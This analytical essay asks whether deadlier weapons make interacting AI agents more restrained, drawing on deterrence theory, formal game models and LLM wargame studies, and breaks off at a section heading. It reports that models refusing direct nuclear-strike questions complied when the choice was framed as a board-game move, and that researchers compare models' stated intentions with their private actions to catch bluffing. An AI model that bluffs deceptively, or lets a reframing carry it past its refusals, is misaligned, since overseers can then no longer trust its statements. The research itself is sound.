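# Do More Destructive Capabilities Make Interacting AI Agents More Restrained or More Reckless?

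## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Deterrence means preventing someone from taking an action by threatening them with a loss if they do. The idea is old, but strategists developed it into a theory after 1945, when they had to explain how two nuclear-armed states could each be able to destroy the other and still avoid war. Their usual answer was that each government avoided starting a war because it expected to lose its cities if it did. Whether this reasoning applies to AI systems now matters in practice, because defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI for crisis planning, as Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence*. These systems learned their behaviour from text or from reward, so we cannot assume that they weigh a threatened loss as a government would.

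An agent's destructive capability is the harm it could do to another, whether or not it ever does. Theorists disagree about what happens when this capability rises. *Coercive Capability in Conflict* (Lawler, Ford and Blegen, 1988) compares two theories. According to bilateral deterrence theory, two equally strong parties will punish each other less often as the harm each can do increases, while conflict spiral theory holds that they will punish each other more often. Deterrence theorists also expect more punishment between unequal parties than between equal ones, whereas spiral theorists expect less. The paper's experiments, in which people bargained in pairs, mostly supported deterrence theory.

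An example from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) illustrates the spiral prediction. A homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other has the same suspicion, so each has a reason to fire first in self-defence. Deadlier guns would make it worse to be the one who waited.

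Both predictions could be right about different opponents. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT course handout based on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work, recommends threats against a state that knows its aims are large, because such a state interprets concessions as weakness. The same threats may frighten or anger a state without such aims and make it more aggressive. Which prediction holds therefore depends largely on whether an agent would attack for what it could win or because it expects an attack (the predatory and preemptive motives in the formal models).

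### Threats, first strikes and ladders

Compellence is the use of threats or harm to make another actor do something or give something up. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling used two cars to explain how it differs from deterrence. A driver who parks across the road deters, because he leaves the other driver to choose between stopping and crashing. A driver who finds the road blocked and threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves is trying to compel. This is harder, because he has to set a deadline, start moving and convince the other driver that he can no longer stop. A study that counts only attacks can miss compellence, because agents with bigger weapons might attack less and demand more.

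Either kind of threat works only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out when the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" won't stop someone who expects to be shot anyway. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that violence can coerce only if the victim can anticipate it and avoid it by giving way.

First-strike advantage is what an actor gains by attacking first rather than letting the other side attack first. Schelling's example was a gunfight in a Western, where either man can kill the other but the one who draws first probably lives. A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with full force after a surprise attack. Missile submarines are the standard example, since an attacker is very unlikely to find them all at once. Schelling argued that if both gunmen could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain much by drawing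 first. The size of an arsenal is a poor measure of this ability, because a side that has to plan for a surprise attack may get as much from 200 safe bombers as from 2,000 of which a tenth would survive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that makes the point exact. Let V be the prize for a successful first strike, π the probability that the strike disarms the opponent, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. Striking pays only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, so V has to exceed

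(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

For simplicity, let I be zero. With an even chance of disarming the opponent, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the prize needed to justify a strike from 100 to 1,000. With a 99% chance, the same change raises it only from about 1 to about 10. If success is certain, D has no effect. In this model, deadlier weapons deter an attacker only to the extent that it expects the opponent to strike back with some of them.

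An escalation ladder is a ranked list of actions, from concession to all-out war, that researchers use to score how far a player escalates. The strategist Herman Kahn drew up a ladder of 44 rungs in the 1960s. Payne adapted it into 30 options, from total surrender through conventional operations to thermonuclear launch. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a shorter scale, on which 0 means passing the turn, 9 means openly arming nuclear weapons and 10 means launching them.

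### Agents that learn

A policy is a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. A learned agent is an AI system that acquired its policy in training, whereas older systems followed hand-written rules.

Many learned agents acquire their policy by trial and reward. The agent acts in a game and receives a score, and a training program adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more frequent. The resulting policy depends heavily on the game. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) trained agents in several variants of one survival game. In one variant, the agents almost always attacked an opponent who came within range, although nothing in the game clearly encouraged competition. In two others, they learned to hold their attack when an opponent was in range. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic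 Behavior* (2026) trained networks of five agents, which learned how often to use an action named "FIRE" on one another. In some training runs, the agents at the edge of the network came to fire indiscriminately for immediate reward, and the group did badly.

A language model in a wargame has been trained on a large body of text and tuned to follow instructions. A researcher then writes a prompt telling it that it leads a nuclear state, and nothing that happens in the crisis changes its policy. Unlike a reward-trained agent, whose behaviour has already been shaped by losing score when destruction occurs, the prompted model encounters destruction as a word in its instructions, and its response depends on what it learned to do with such words.

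That makes the prompt a large part of the experiment. Several of the nine models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in a board game. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The prompt gave each model a one-line character, either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff in the prompt was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish line than under the cooperative one, so a role assigned in a prompt evidently does not guarantee the behaviour it suggests.

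### Capability, willingness and belief

Having a weapon, being willing to use it and having others believe in that willingness are separate facts, though discussions of deterrence often treat them as one. Schelling illustrated the difference with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies explosives to anarchists. The chemist carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the trigger, and the London police leave him alone. He explains that he is safe because the police believe he would blow himself up, and that the explosive alone would not protect him.

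This last element is credibility, the degree to which the other side believes that an actor will carry out a threat or promise. Credibility can vary while the arsenal stays the same. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would launch missiles to defend France. The other side can also believe a threat that an actor lacks the weapons to carry out. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly "automatically" if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev may have had no missiles that could reach Washington at the time.

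More destructive capability can reduce credibility. In Schelling's example, a rioting crowd may not believe that tank crews would crush people or open fire, so a mildly electrified bumper protects a tank better than its guns do. Zagare builds a general argument on this in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*. He defines a capable threat as one that would leave the other side worse off than if it had not acted, and a credible threat as one that its maker would rationally carry out. (His "credible" is closer to willingness than to belief.) For him, the best threat is harmful enough to deter, but not so harmful that nobody expects its maker to carry it out. Classical theorists such as Kenneth Waltz saw no such upper limit and expected the risk of war to keep falling as war became more destructive.

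With AI agents, a researcher can observe these elements separately. The rules of the simulation fix what each side possesses. In Payne's design, each model also forecasts its opponent's next move, then announces an intention in public and chooses an action in private. The two need not match, so a researcher can compare them to see when a model is bluffing, and can use the opponent's forecasts to see whether it believes the model.

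### What counts as restraint

"More restrained" can mean that agents start fewer conflicts or that their conflicts stay smaller once they begin. One can happen without the other. The stability–instability paradox, for example, is the claim that severe wars may become rarer while minor clashes become more common. A good study therefore reports frequency and severity separately. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated creatures that can attack one another, counting both attacks per agent and killings per attack.

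In the simplest case, expected harm is the probability of a conflict multiplied by the loss if one occurs. Suppose a conflict would cause a loss of 100 and has a 10% chance of happening. Expected harm is 0.10 × 100 = 10. Now suppose that new weapons raise the loss to 1,000 and the agents become much more careful, so the chance drops to 2%. Expected harm doubles to 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, even though conflicts are one fifth as likely. Someone who only counted conflicts would see the restraint but miss the added harm. The chance would have to fall to 1% to keep expected harm at 10. In general, if losses grow by some factor, the probability of conflict has to shrink by more than that factor for expected harm to fall.

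Zagare applies a version of this reasoning to the spread of nuclear weapons. He accepts that, other things being equal, these weapons make deterrence more likely to succeed, but he opposes their spread because he considers the risk of a massive breakdown too great. Even expected harm may understate the problem, since a loss that nobody can recover from is arguably worse than ten losses a tenth its size.

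Small risks are also hard to measure. If each simulated crisis has a 2% chance of ending in war, a researcher who runs 50 of them has about a 36% chance of seeing no war. With 21 games, the size of Payne's tournament, the chance is about 65%. Seeing no war in a few dozen games is therefore weak evidence that the expected harm is low.

An outcome may also be absent for reasons unrelated to restraint. In *Age of LLM* (2026), language models fought one-on-one strategy games, and 46 matches ended with a nuclear launch, but mutual destruction never occurred. This is weak evidence of deterrence or caution, because launches were secret and both sides' moves took effect at the same time, so the losing model could not know that it should fire back. The paper itself attributes the result mainly to this design. It also reports a more modest finding, that no losing model with a missile silo launched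 merely because it suspected an attack was coming.

### The test that would settle it

To isolate the effect of destructiveness, a researcher would change only how much harm the weapons inflict. The agents, their goals, the scenario, the order of moves, what each side can see, the attacker's prize and the victim's chance of surviving to retaliate would all stay the same. Both sides' weapons would have to change together, because arming one side more heavily also shifts the balance of power. The researcher would then run many crises at several levels of damage, record how often conflict starts and how severe it gets, and estimate the expected harm.

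Hardly anyone has varied the destructive capability of interacting AI agents to see how their restraint changes. Lawler and colleagues came close, varying the amount of coercive power directly, but with human subjects. Other experiments vary something else. Abbink and colleagues (2019) let people buy weapons and strike first in a laboratory arms race, but their reported findings concern whether players could see each other's stockpiles, whether power was balanced and whether the two sides traded. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* gives nuclear weapons to only one side and rules out retaliation, so mutual deterrence cannot arise.

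Among artificial agents, Bejjani and colleagues come closest to a clean comparison. Their simulated creatures have small neural networks and no reward. Those that gather enough resources reproduce, and their behavior evolves through mutation and selection. The researchers compared populations whose attacks did 10, 5 or 2.5 points of damage, where 10 was enough to kill any creature in one hit. Halving the damage from 10 to 5 considerably reduced both attacks per agent and killings per attack, and cutting it again to 2.5 made little further difference. Deadlier weapons therefore went with more violence, which counts against the deterrence prediction. But a creature killed in one hit cannot hit back, and its killer can eat what it was carrying, so raising the damage also made attacks more profitable and retaliation less likely. The result is therefore much more informative about predators than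 about armed rivals who can both retaliate.

Wargames with language models tend to change several things at once. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave one of two AI-played nuclear states additional tactical nuclear weapons, and in a later game gave it an explicit objective, with only a few runs of each. They say their setup also differs from Payne's in at least two ways and that they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single fixed version of one model in a single scenario, varying the format of the moves and the source of the goals separately. They do not propose varying the power of the weapons, but the same design could test it.

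Experiments on language models also need a control for the size of the numbers in the prompt. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in their prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory this only changes the units, not the game, but the models' cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. So if a researcher raises the losses from war tenfold in a prompt and a model becomes more cautious, the larger numbers alone might be responsible. A second version of the prompt, with every gain and loss ten times larger, would help to show how much of the change they explain.

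## Formal models: when deadlier weapons keep the peace and when they do not

The simplest model of a standoff is a game in which two players simultaneously make a single choice between restraint and attack. Each player faces four possible outcomes: both players hold back, both attack, only it attacks, or only its opponent attacks. A player's best choice depends on how it ranks these outcomes. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives the rankings for three games that political scientists often use.

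| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | I attack alone | Both hold back | Both attack | I hold back alone |
| Stag hunt | Both hold back | I attack alone | Both attack | I hold back alone |
| Chicken | I attack alone | Both hold back | I hold back alone | Both attack |

In the stag hunt, hunters can trap a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them could leave to chase a rabbit. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

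### How a deadlier war changes the game

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each player, attacking alone 4, holding back while the other attacks 0, and mutual attack 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by attacking whatever the opponent does. If deadlier weapons lower the value of mutual attack to −1, a player who expects an attack does better to give way and get 0. The game is then chicken. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, says this change happens once mutual attack is harmful enough for both sides to rank it last.

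Restraint in chicken is one-sided. The game has two obvious equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In each, one player attacks and the other gives way. Both players would like to be the attacker, so Jervis expects them to make commitments they can't escape or pretend not to understand the danger.

In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. If each player loses c from mutual attack and the other payoffs stay the same, each attacks with probability 1/(1 + c). Raising c from 1 to 9 cuts that probability from 50% to 10%, and the chance that both attack from 25% to 1%. The expected loss from mutual attack falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so here deadlier weapons reduce expected harm. But this is an odd equilibrium to rely on, because each player has to attack just often enough to leave the other indifferent between attacking and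 holding back.

The step from prisoner's dilemma to chicken also assumes that deadlier weapons make only mutual attack worse. Normally they would also hurt a victim who held back. If the payoff for holding back alone also drops, from 0 to −2, the payoffs keep their original ranking and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If, in addition, the victim can retaliate, so that the payoff for attacking alone drops from 4 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. The same rise in destructive capability can therefore lead to any of the three games, depending on who suffers the damage.

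The mathematician John von Neumann thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a prisoner's dilemma and that the only defensible policy was to attack immediately. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, accepts this conclusion for rational, self-interested players who have some chance of destroying the other side's weapons or its will to retaliate. Since neither government attacked, Field infers that deterrence works only between players who are not entirely rational or self-interested. That inference seems hasty, because the two governments faced the same choice every day, and attacking would have meant giving up all the later days of peace. In a model that counts those days, even completely selfish players can keep the peace.

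### Greed and fear as separate motives

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, built such a model. In each period, two groups choose between peace and attack. As long as both choose peace, each receives a benefit π and the game goes on. The first attack ends it, and each group then receives a single payoff that stands for the whole war that follows:

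- F if it struck first,
- W if both attacked at once,
- S if the other side struck first.

F is larger than W and W is larger than S, so there is a first-strike advantage.

The value of permanent peace is V = π/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight a group gives to the next period relative to the present. For example, V is 12 when π = 1.2 and δ = 0.9. The predatory motive is F − V, what a group gains by attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive motive is W − S, the loss it avoids by attacking when the opponent is about to attack.

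Suppose first that the benefit of peace is common knowledge, meaning that both groups know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Then peace can last if F is no larger than V. W and S don't matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects an attack. Adding weapons on both sides lowers F, so it always makes peace easier to keep, which is the standard argument for deterrence.

The second version adds strategic risk. Each group now sees the benefit of peace with a small private error, so it can't be sure how the other group reads the situation. In the most peaceful equilibrium, each group holds back if its reading is above some cutoff and attacks if it is below. Consider a group whose reading falls exactly on the cutoff. The other group's reading is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so the chance of an attack is about one half. Holding back is then worth (V + S)/2 on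 average and attacking is worth (F + W)/2. Holding back is better only if

F + W − S < V.

In other words, the predatory and preemptive motives must add up to less than zero. Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove that this stricter condition still applies when the errors become arbitrarily small. Fear matters even when both groups are almost perfectly informed, because a group near the cutoff must worry that its opponent is also near the cutoff and has the same worry. Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether rational players could fall into a "multiplier" of this kind, in which each side's fear of the other's fear makes an attack more likely. In this model they can, if W − S is large enough.

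Each condition makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Since W is larger than S, a group that is certain it will be attacked should attack too. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium however destructive the weapons are.

### A worked example

To say how weapons affect F, W and S, Chassang and Padro i Miquel add a simple account of war. The two sides fight over a prize m. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the effective weapons, and each suffers damage D that depends on the effective weapons of its opponent. Surprise multiplies the attacker's weapons by a factor ρF greater than 1 and the victim's by a factor ρS less than 1. If both sides have the same stock k, then

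F = m·ρF/(ρF + ρS) − D(ρS·k)

W = m/2 − D(k)

S = m·ρS/(ρF + ρS) − D(ρF·k).

In this example, the prize is worth 10, permanent peace is worth 12, the first-mover factor is 2 and the second-mover factor is 0.5. Each effective weapon does one unit of damage, up to a maximum of 8, after which there is nothing left to destroy. The cap is an addition for illustration. The original model does not specify the damage function but treats it as bounded.

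At a stock of 4, a surprise attacker fights with the equivalent of 8 weapons against 2. Its 80% chance of the prize is worth 8, and it suffers 2 in damage, so F = 6. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of the prize and suffers 4 in damage, so W = 1. The victim of a surprise attack has a 20% chance of the prize and suffers 8 in damage, so S = −6. The other rows are calculated the same way, and a stock of 0 stands for tiny but equal stocks.

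| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | W − S | F + W − S | Highest chance of attack at which holding back still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 57% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | −6 | 7 | 13 | 46% |
| 8 | 4 | −3 | −6 | 3 | 7 | 73% |
| 16 | 0 | −3 | −6 | 3 | 3 | 80% |

F is below 12 in every row and falls as the stocks grow, so under common knowledge peace is always possible and gets steadily easier to keep. Under strategic risk, peace requires F + W − S to be below 12. It fails at a stock of 4 and would fail at any stock between 2 and about 4.7.

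The last column gives the same result in another form. A player who thinks the opponent will attack with probability q should hold back if (1 − q)(V − F) is larger than q(W − S). At a stock of 4, q must be below 46% for this to hold. A player at the cutoff puts q at about 50%, so it attacks.

The dangerous range exists because extra weapons harm the players unequally. Up to a stock of 4, adding one weapon to each side lowers the payoff of a surprise attacker by 0.5, of a player in a simultaneous war by 1 and of the victim of a surprise attack by 2. The temptation to attack a peaceful opponent therefore falls by 0.5, but the advantage of fighting a simultaneous war over being the victim rises by 1. Beyond 4, a surprise attack already destroys everything the victim has, so extra weapons can't make the victim worse off, but they still increase the losses of anyone who attacks.

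If damage rises linearly with the number of weapons, adding weapons makes peace easier only when 1 + ρS is greater than ρF. Here ρS is 0.5 and ρF is 2, so added weapons make peace harder until the cap takes effect. If surprise mattered less, with ρS at 0.8 and ρF at 1.2, every added weapon would make peace easier.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove a general version of this. Under strategic risk, peace is easiest to sustain when weapon stocks are very large, if damage is bounded. But if damage rises steeply over some range, as when machine guns replace traditional weapons, more weapons can make war more likely within that range. They suggest that this reconciles the common beliefs that nuclear weapons helped keep the Cold War cold and that semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The model fits both beliefs but doesn't test either. As they acknowledge, it can produce many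 patterns depending on the shape of the damage function, so it predicts little about a new weapon until someone estimates how much damage each side would suffer in each kind of war.

Disarmament can also break the peace in this example. Two sides with 16 weapons each are comfortably at peace, with F + W − S at 3. If they agree to cut their stocks to 4 each and both comply, the figure rises to 13 and peace breaks down.

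### Why a secure second strike removes the problem

In the row with 16 weapons, a surprise attack halves the victim's effective force to 8, which is still enough to do the maximum damage. Having so many weapons gives the victim a secure second strike. Weapons that an attacker can't destroy can provide the same protection.

Changing only the second-mover factor shows this. If it is 0, a surprise attack disarms the victim completely. F is then 10 at every stock, because the attacker always wins the prize and never suffers retaliation. F + W − S is 15, 19, 15 and 15 in the four rows, so peace fails in all of them, and no stock of weapons would make it possible. If the factor is 1, the victim retaliates with its full force. At a stock of 4, F falls to about 2.7 and F + W − S to about 8.3, and peace is possible in all four rows.

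Some preemptive motive remains in that case, because the attacker's own weapons still work better with surprise. If surprise gives neither side an advantage, F, W and S are all equal, the preemptive motive is zero, and the stricter condition reduces to the simple one, F < V. More destructive weapons then help keep the peace, as deterrence theorists expect.

Cold War strategists argued about this point. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND Corporation essay, questioned the popular belief that two nuclear powers necessarily deter each other. Jervis describes the best situation as one where a state would not suffer greatly if others exploited it but would if cooperation broke down. He adds that mutual deterrence comes close to this when neither side can protect itself. He also reports that some American analysts around 1960 thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened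 its missiles against attack. Schelling pointed out that the usual answer about missile limits can reverse when negotiators consider how many missiles would survive a first strike, as in the example of the cut from 16 to 4.

Protecting a country's people is different from protecting its ability to retaliate. A companion paper, *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008), considers a missile shield that only one side has. The shield reduces the damage from a surprise attack on its owner, so the owner has less to fear. But it also reduces the damage from retaliation if the owner attacks first, which makes attacking more tempting. The first effect lasts for one period and the second for the rest of the war, so a shield tends to be destabilizing when players care a lot about the future. An alliance whose members help only the victim of an unprovoked attack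 avoids this trade-off and makes peace easier to sustain under strategic risk, as long as the allies can tell who attacked first.

Outside intervention has a similar double effect. If both sides expect peacekeepers to end a war after some delay, war is a milder punishment for the attacker but also less harmful to the victim. In the first model, expecting late intervention helps keep the peace if the advantage of striking first keeps growing as the war goes on. If victims can recover and hit back, it makes peace harder to keep, unless the peacekeepers would come early.

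### When unequal strength helps

Under common knowledge, giving one side more weapons makes peace harder to keep, because it raises the stronger side's payoff from attacking. Under strategic risk, it can make peace easier to keep. The stronger side has less to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side gains little by striking first because it will probably lose either way.

For unequal players, the condition for peace multiplies the motives of the two sides. With the subscripts 1 and 2 for the players, and both V − F₁ and V − F₂ positive, peace is possible if

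(V − F₁)(V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂).

When both sides in the worked example have 4 weapons, the left side of the inequality is 6 × 6 = 36 and the right side is 7 × 7 = 49, so peace fails. If one side has 8 weapons and the other still has 4, the stronger side's V − F falls to about 5.1, so it is more tempted to attack. The weaker side's V − F rises to about 9.3, which brings the product to about 48. The preemptive motives are now about 7.3 for the stronger side and 2.2 for the weaker, and their product is only about 16, so peace becomes possible. Nearly all of the change comes from the weaker side, which no longer has much reason to strike first.

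The two versions of the model reproduce the disagreement between deterrence theory and conflict spiral theory about unequal parties. Deterrence theory is right if temptation is the only motive, and conflict spiral theory can be right if fear is the main motive.

The weaker side still needs some weapons. Suppose peace is worth only 9 and one side is overwhelmingly stronger. If the weaker side has 4 weapons, the stronger side gets 8 from attacking, so peace can last. If the weaker side has none, the stronger side gets 10 from attacking and does so to take the prize. So the result doesn't support giving one party a monopoly on force.

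### Costly war as leverage

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) also finds that conflict can become more likely before it becomes less likely, but for a different reason. Two players share a disputed territory. Each can leave the border alone or make an irreversible challenge by sending its army to seize more land. If both challenge, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. Each player knows how much making a challenge would harm it, through sanctions or lost reputation for example, but doesn't know how much making one would harm the other player.

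A player will concede more territory to avoid a costlier war. So as the cost of war rises, a challenge wins more territory, and at first this gain outweighs the greater danger of colliding with another challenger. Eventually the opponent would rather give up everything than fight, so any further rise in the cost of war wins the challenger nothing more and only deters challenges. For two equal players who value the whole territory at 1, the turning point comes when φ + θ = 1/2, where φ is the cost of war and θ is the amount by which moving first raises a player's chance of winning.

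They give a numerical example in which moving first brings no advantage and war costs each side 0.5. Each player challenges with a probability of 20%, so war breaks out 4% of the time. Changing only the cost of war in that example gives these results:

| Cost of war to each side | Share of territory claimed | Chance that a player challenges | Chance of war | Expected cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
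| 0.2 | 80% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 4.0% | 0.020 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 14% | 2.0% | 0.020 |

Between the first row and the second, war becomes more frequent and causes greater losses. Between the second and the third, it becomes half as frequent but causes twice the losses, so the expected loss hardly changes.

Baliga and Sjöström also work out when a player becomes more willing to challenge if it thinks the other is more likely to. This happens when the first-mover advantage is large, war does fairly little damage, and players care more about keeping their own land than about gaining the same amount from the opponent. Some players lose so little by challenging that they will do it whatever happens. Players who would lose slightly more challenge because they are afraid of meeting one of these, players who would lose more still are afraid of them in turn, and so on, in what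 the paper calls a "hawkish cascade". When war does a lot of damage, the relationship reverses and the game resembles chicken. Players then challenge because they think the opponent will back down, so reassuring the opponent can invite a challenge.

This looks inconsistent with Chassang and Padro i Miquel, who find that deadlier weapons can increase fear, but the models differ in what the victim can do. In the territorial game, a player who holds back never ends up in a war against its will, because it can always concede. Baliga and Sjöström say in a footnote that if players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to conflict, a high cost of war and a large first-mover advantage could make each player's fear increase the other's in their model too. So when judging whether AI agents will be careful with very destructive weapons, it helps to know whether the target of an attack could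 still concede. The main danger is extortion if it could, and a preemptive strike if it couldn't.

When a weaker player starts to catch up with a stronger one whose larger territory matches its strength, the risk of war first rises. Once the player catching up is strong enough, the other becomes so reluctant to fight that the risk falls again.

### Assumptions that a learned agent may break

All of these results assume that each player has stable payoffs. Jervis doubted this even for states, since leaders can be replaced and values can shift. Further training or a different prompt may change the goals a learned agent appears to pursue. Its choices may not even fit a consistent set of payoffs, as the language models' responses to rescaled payoffs in Han and colleagues' experiment suggest.

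Peace also depends on how much weight an agent gives to the future. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and F, W and S stay the same, the value of peace drops from 12 to 6. Peace under strategic risk is then possible only in the row with 16 weapons. Baliga and Sjöström find a similar effect when they repeat their numerical example over two rounds. Players who care only about the present challenge 20% of the time, while players who care about both rounds make no challenges in the first, because a player who loses land would be more aggressive in the second. The payoffs and time horizon an agent gets from training therefore affect whether peace holds as much as the weapons do.

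An agent may prefer mutual conflict to mutual peace. Oye calls this game Deadlock and advises researchers who observe conflict to consider it before asking why the players failed to cooperate. If training rewarded an agent for fighting, its aggression might have little to do with the size of its arsenal.

The models also assume equilibrium play, in which each player's expectations about the other are correct. The 50% chance of attack at the cutoff depends on this assumption, and a learned agent may expect a quite different chance. In the worked example, an agent that put the chance of attack at 5% would hold back at all four stocks. At 60% it would attack at stocks of 0 and 4, and at 90% it would attack at every stock. For such agents, the last column of the first table is probably more useful than the equilibrium condition, because it shows how likely an agent can think an attack is and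 still hold back. A researcher could compare those values with an agent's own forecasts of its opponent, which Payne collected from language models.

Finally, the players in both models know how large the first-strike advantage is. Experimenters can tell people the payoffs in a laboratory first-strike game, but an agent in an unfamiliar conflict would have to guess whether its attack would disarm the opponent. It would also have to guess whether fighting could stay limited, an option that neither model includes. (*Conflicts that leave something to chance* does model conventional fighting that carries a risk of nuclear war.)

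Baliga and Sjöström cite the First World War as a case in which states misjudged this. Germany and Britain believed before the war that attackers had the advantage, but trench warfare favoured defenders. In the worked example, suppose that both sides have 4 weapons and surprise actually brings no advantage, so that F, W and S are all 1. Peace is worth 12 and should be easy to keep. But if both sides believe that the factors are 2 and 0.5, they will act as though F + W − S were 13, and each will have reason to attack first.

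## The stability–instability paradox and the record of nuclear states

The models above mostly give each side a single choice between peace and attack, but nuclear states can also send soldiers across a disputed border, arm an insurgent group or shoot down an aircraft without starting an all-out war. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear standoff makes these smaller attacks more likely. If each side has a secure second strike, neither will start a nuclear war, because that would be suicide. But then neither can credibly threaten one in response to a minor attack, so an aggressor only has to worry about how the minor conflict will go. Jervis restated the argument in 1984, writing that the safer two rivals are from all-out nuclear war, the less stable the balance between them becomes "at lower levels of violence".

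Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, finds the same idea in a 1954 remark by the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart about the hydrogen bomb. This was a practical problem for the United States at the time, because the Eisenhower administration had threatened massive nuclear retaliation partly to discourage small acts of aggression. According to Krepon, the administration soon had to qualify this doctrine because the Soviet Union could also retaliate massively and might test the threat.

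Schelling's answer was that nobody can be sure a small war will stay small. A radar operator may misread a signal, a commander may act without orders, or a conventional strike may happen to hit the other side's nuclear command posts. Any of this can happen without either government choosing to start a nuclear war. Schelling thought raising the risk of a larger war was a main consequence of fighting a limited one, and possibly a main purpose. Jervis came to a similar view. In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) point out that Jervis, later in the book containing his restatement, doubts that small wars become more likely, because a challenger can't be sure of keeping control.

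Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of this risk. One side creates a danger of disaster that it doesn't fully control, and leaves the other to decide whether to back down. Schelling compared it to rocking a boat that both sides are sitting in. The side willing to tolerate more danger gets its way.

### A probe with a small chance of disaster

Suppose a challenger would gain 10 from a small attack, or probe, and would lose L in an all-out war. If it believes the probe has probability q of starting such a war, its expected loss is q × L, and it goes ahead if this is less than 10.

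| Cost of all-out war (L) | Believed chance of all-out war (q) | Expected cost | Challenger's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 | Holds back |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | Holds back |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | Holds back |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | Probes |

If beliefs stay the same, deadlier weapons strengthen deterrence, as the second row shows. In the last row, war is ten times as destructive, but carrying out the threat looks so suicidal that the challenger considers escalation one fortieth as likely as before and goes ahead with the probe. The paradox therefore arises only if the perceived chance of escalation falls by a larger factor than the destructiveness of war rises.

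Whether that happens depends on where q comes from. It includes both the chance that the defender will escalate deliberately and the chance that the war will escalate by accident. Deadlier weapons could push the first close to zero, as Snyder argued, but there is no obvious reason for them to lower the second. At L = 1,000, a 2% chance of accidental escalation is enough to deter the challenger even if it is certain that the defender would never choose nuclear war, but a 0.5% chance is not. Snyder and Schelling therefore disagree largely about how likely accidental escalation is.

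The challenger may also misjudge that probability. Kapur (2005), in *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, notes that the chance of nuclear escalation is "not an objective fact" but depends on how decision-makers see the situation. The perceived chance is the q that determines whether the challenger attacks, but the expected harm depends on the actual chance. If the challenger believes 0.5% and the true figure is 2%, it accepts an expected loss of 20 for a gain of 10. With L = 100, the same mistake would have raised its expected loss by only 1.5, rather than 15.

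In brinkmanship, both players can change q. Suppose the defender would lose 30 by giving way, the challenger would lose 10, and each would lose 1,000 in an all-out war. The defender can then tolerate a risk of war of up to 3% and the challenger only 1%, so the challenger should back down if the defender can raise the risk to 2%. If the loss from war, L, is 100 instead, the limits are 30% and 10%, and the defender has to raise the risk to about 20%. The defender wins in both cases, and the expected loss from the risk it creates is 20 each time. When players can set the risk precisely, deadlier weapons mainly change how much risk is needed to win.

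Real players can't control the risk of war so precisely. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain that a sensible strategist uses the smallest threat that will work, because although a successful threat never has to be carried out, a threat can fail or its maker can carry it out by accident. In the example, a defender that can't keep the risk below 5% could still practise brinkmanship when the loss from war is 100, but not when it is 1,000. Dixit and colleagues also fitted numbers to a model of the Cuban missile crisis, and the results suggested that the two sides had come very close to the brink.

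### Three models of limited war

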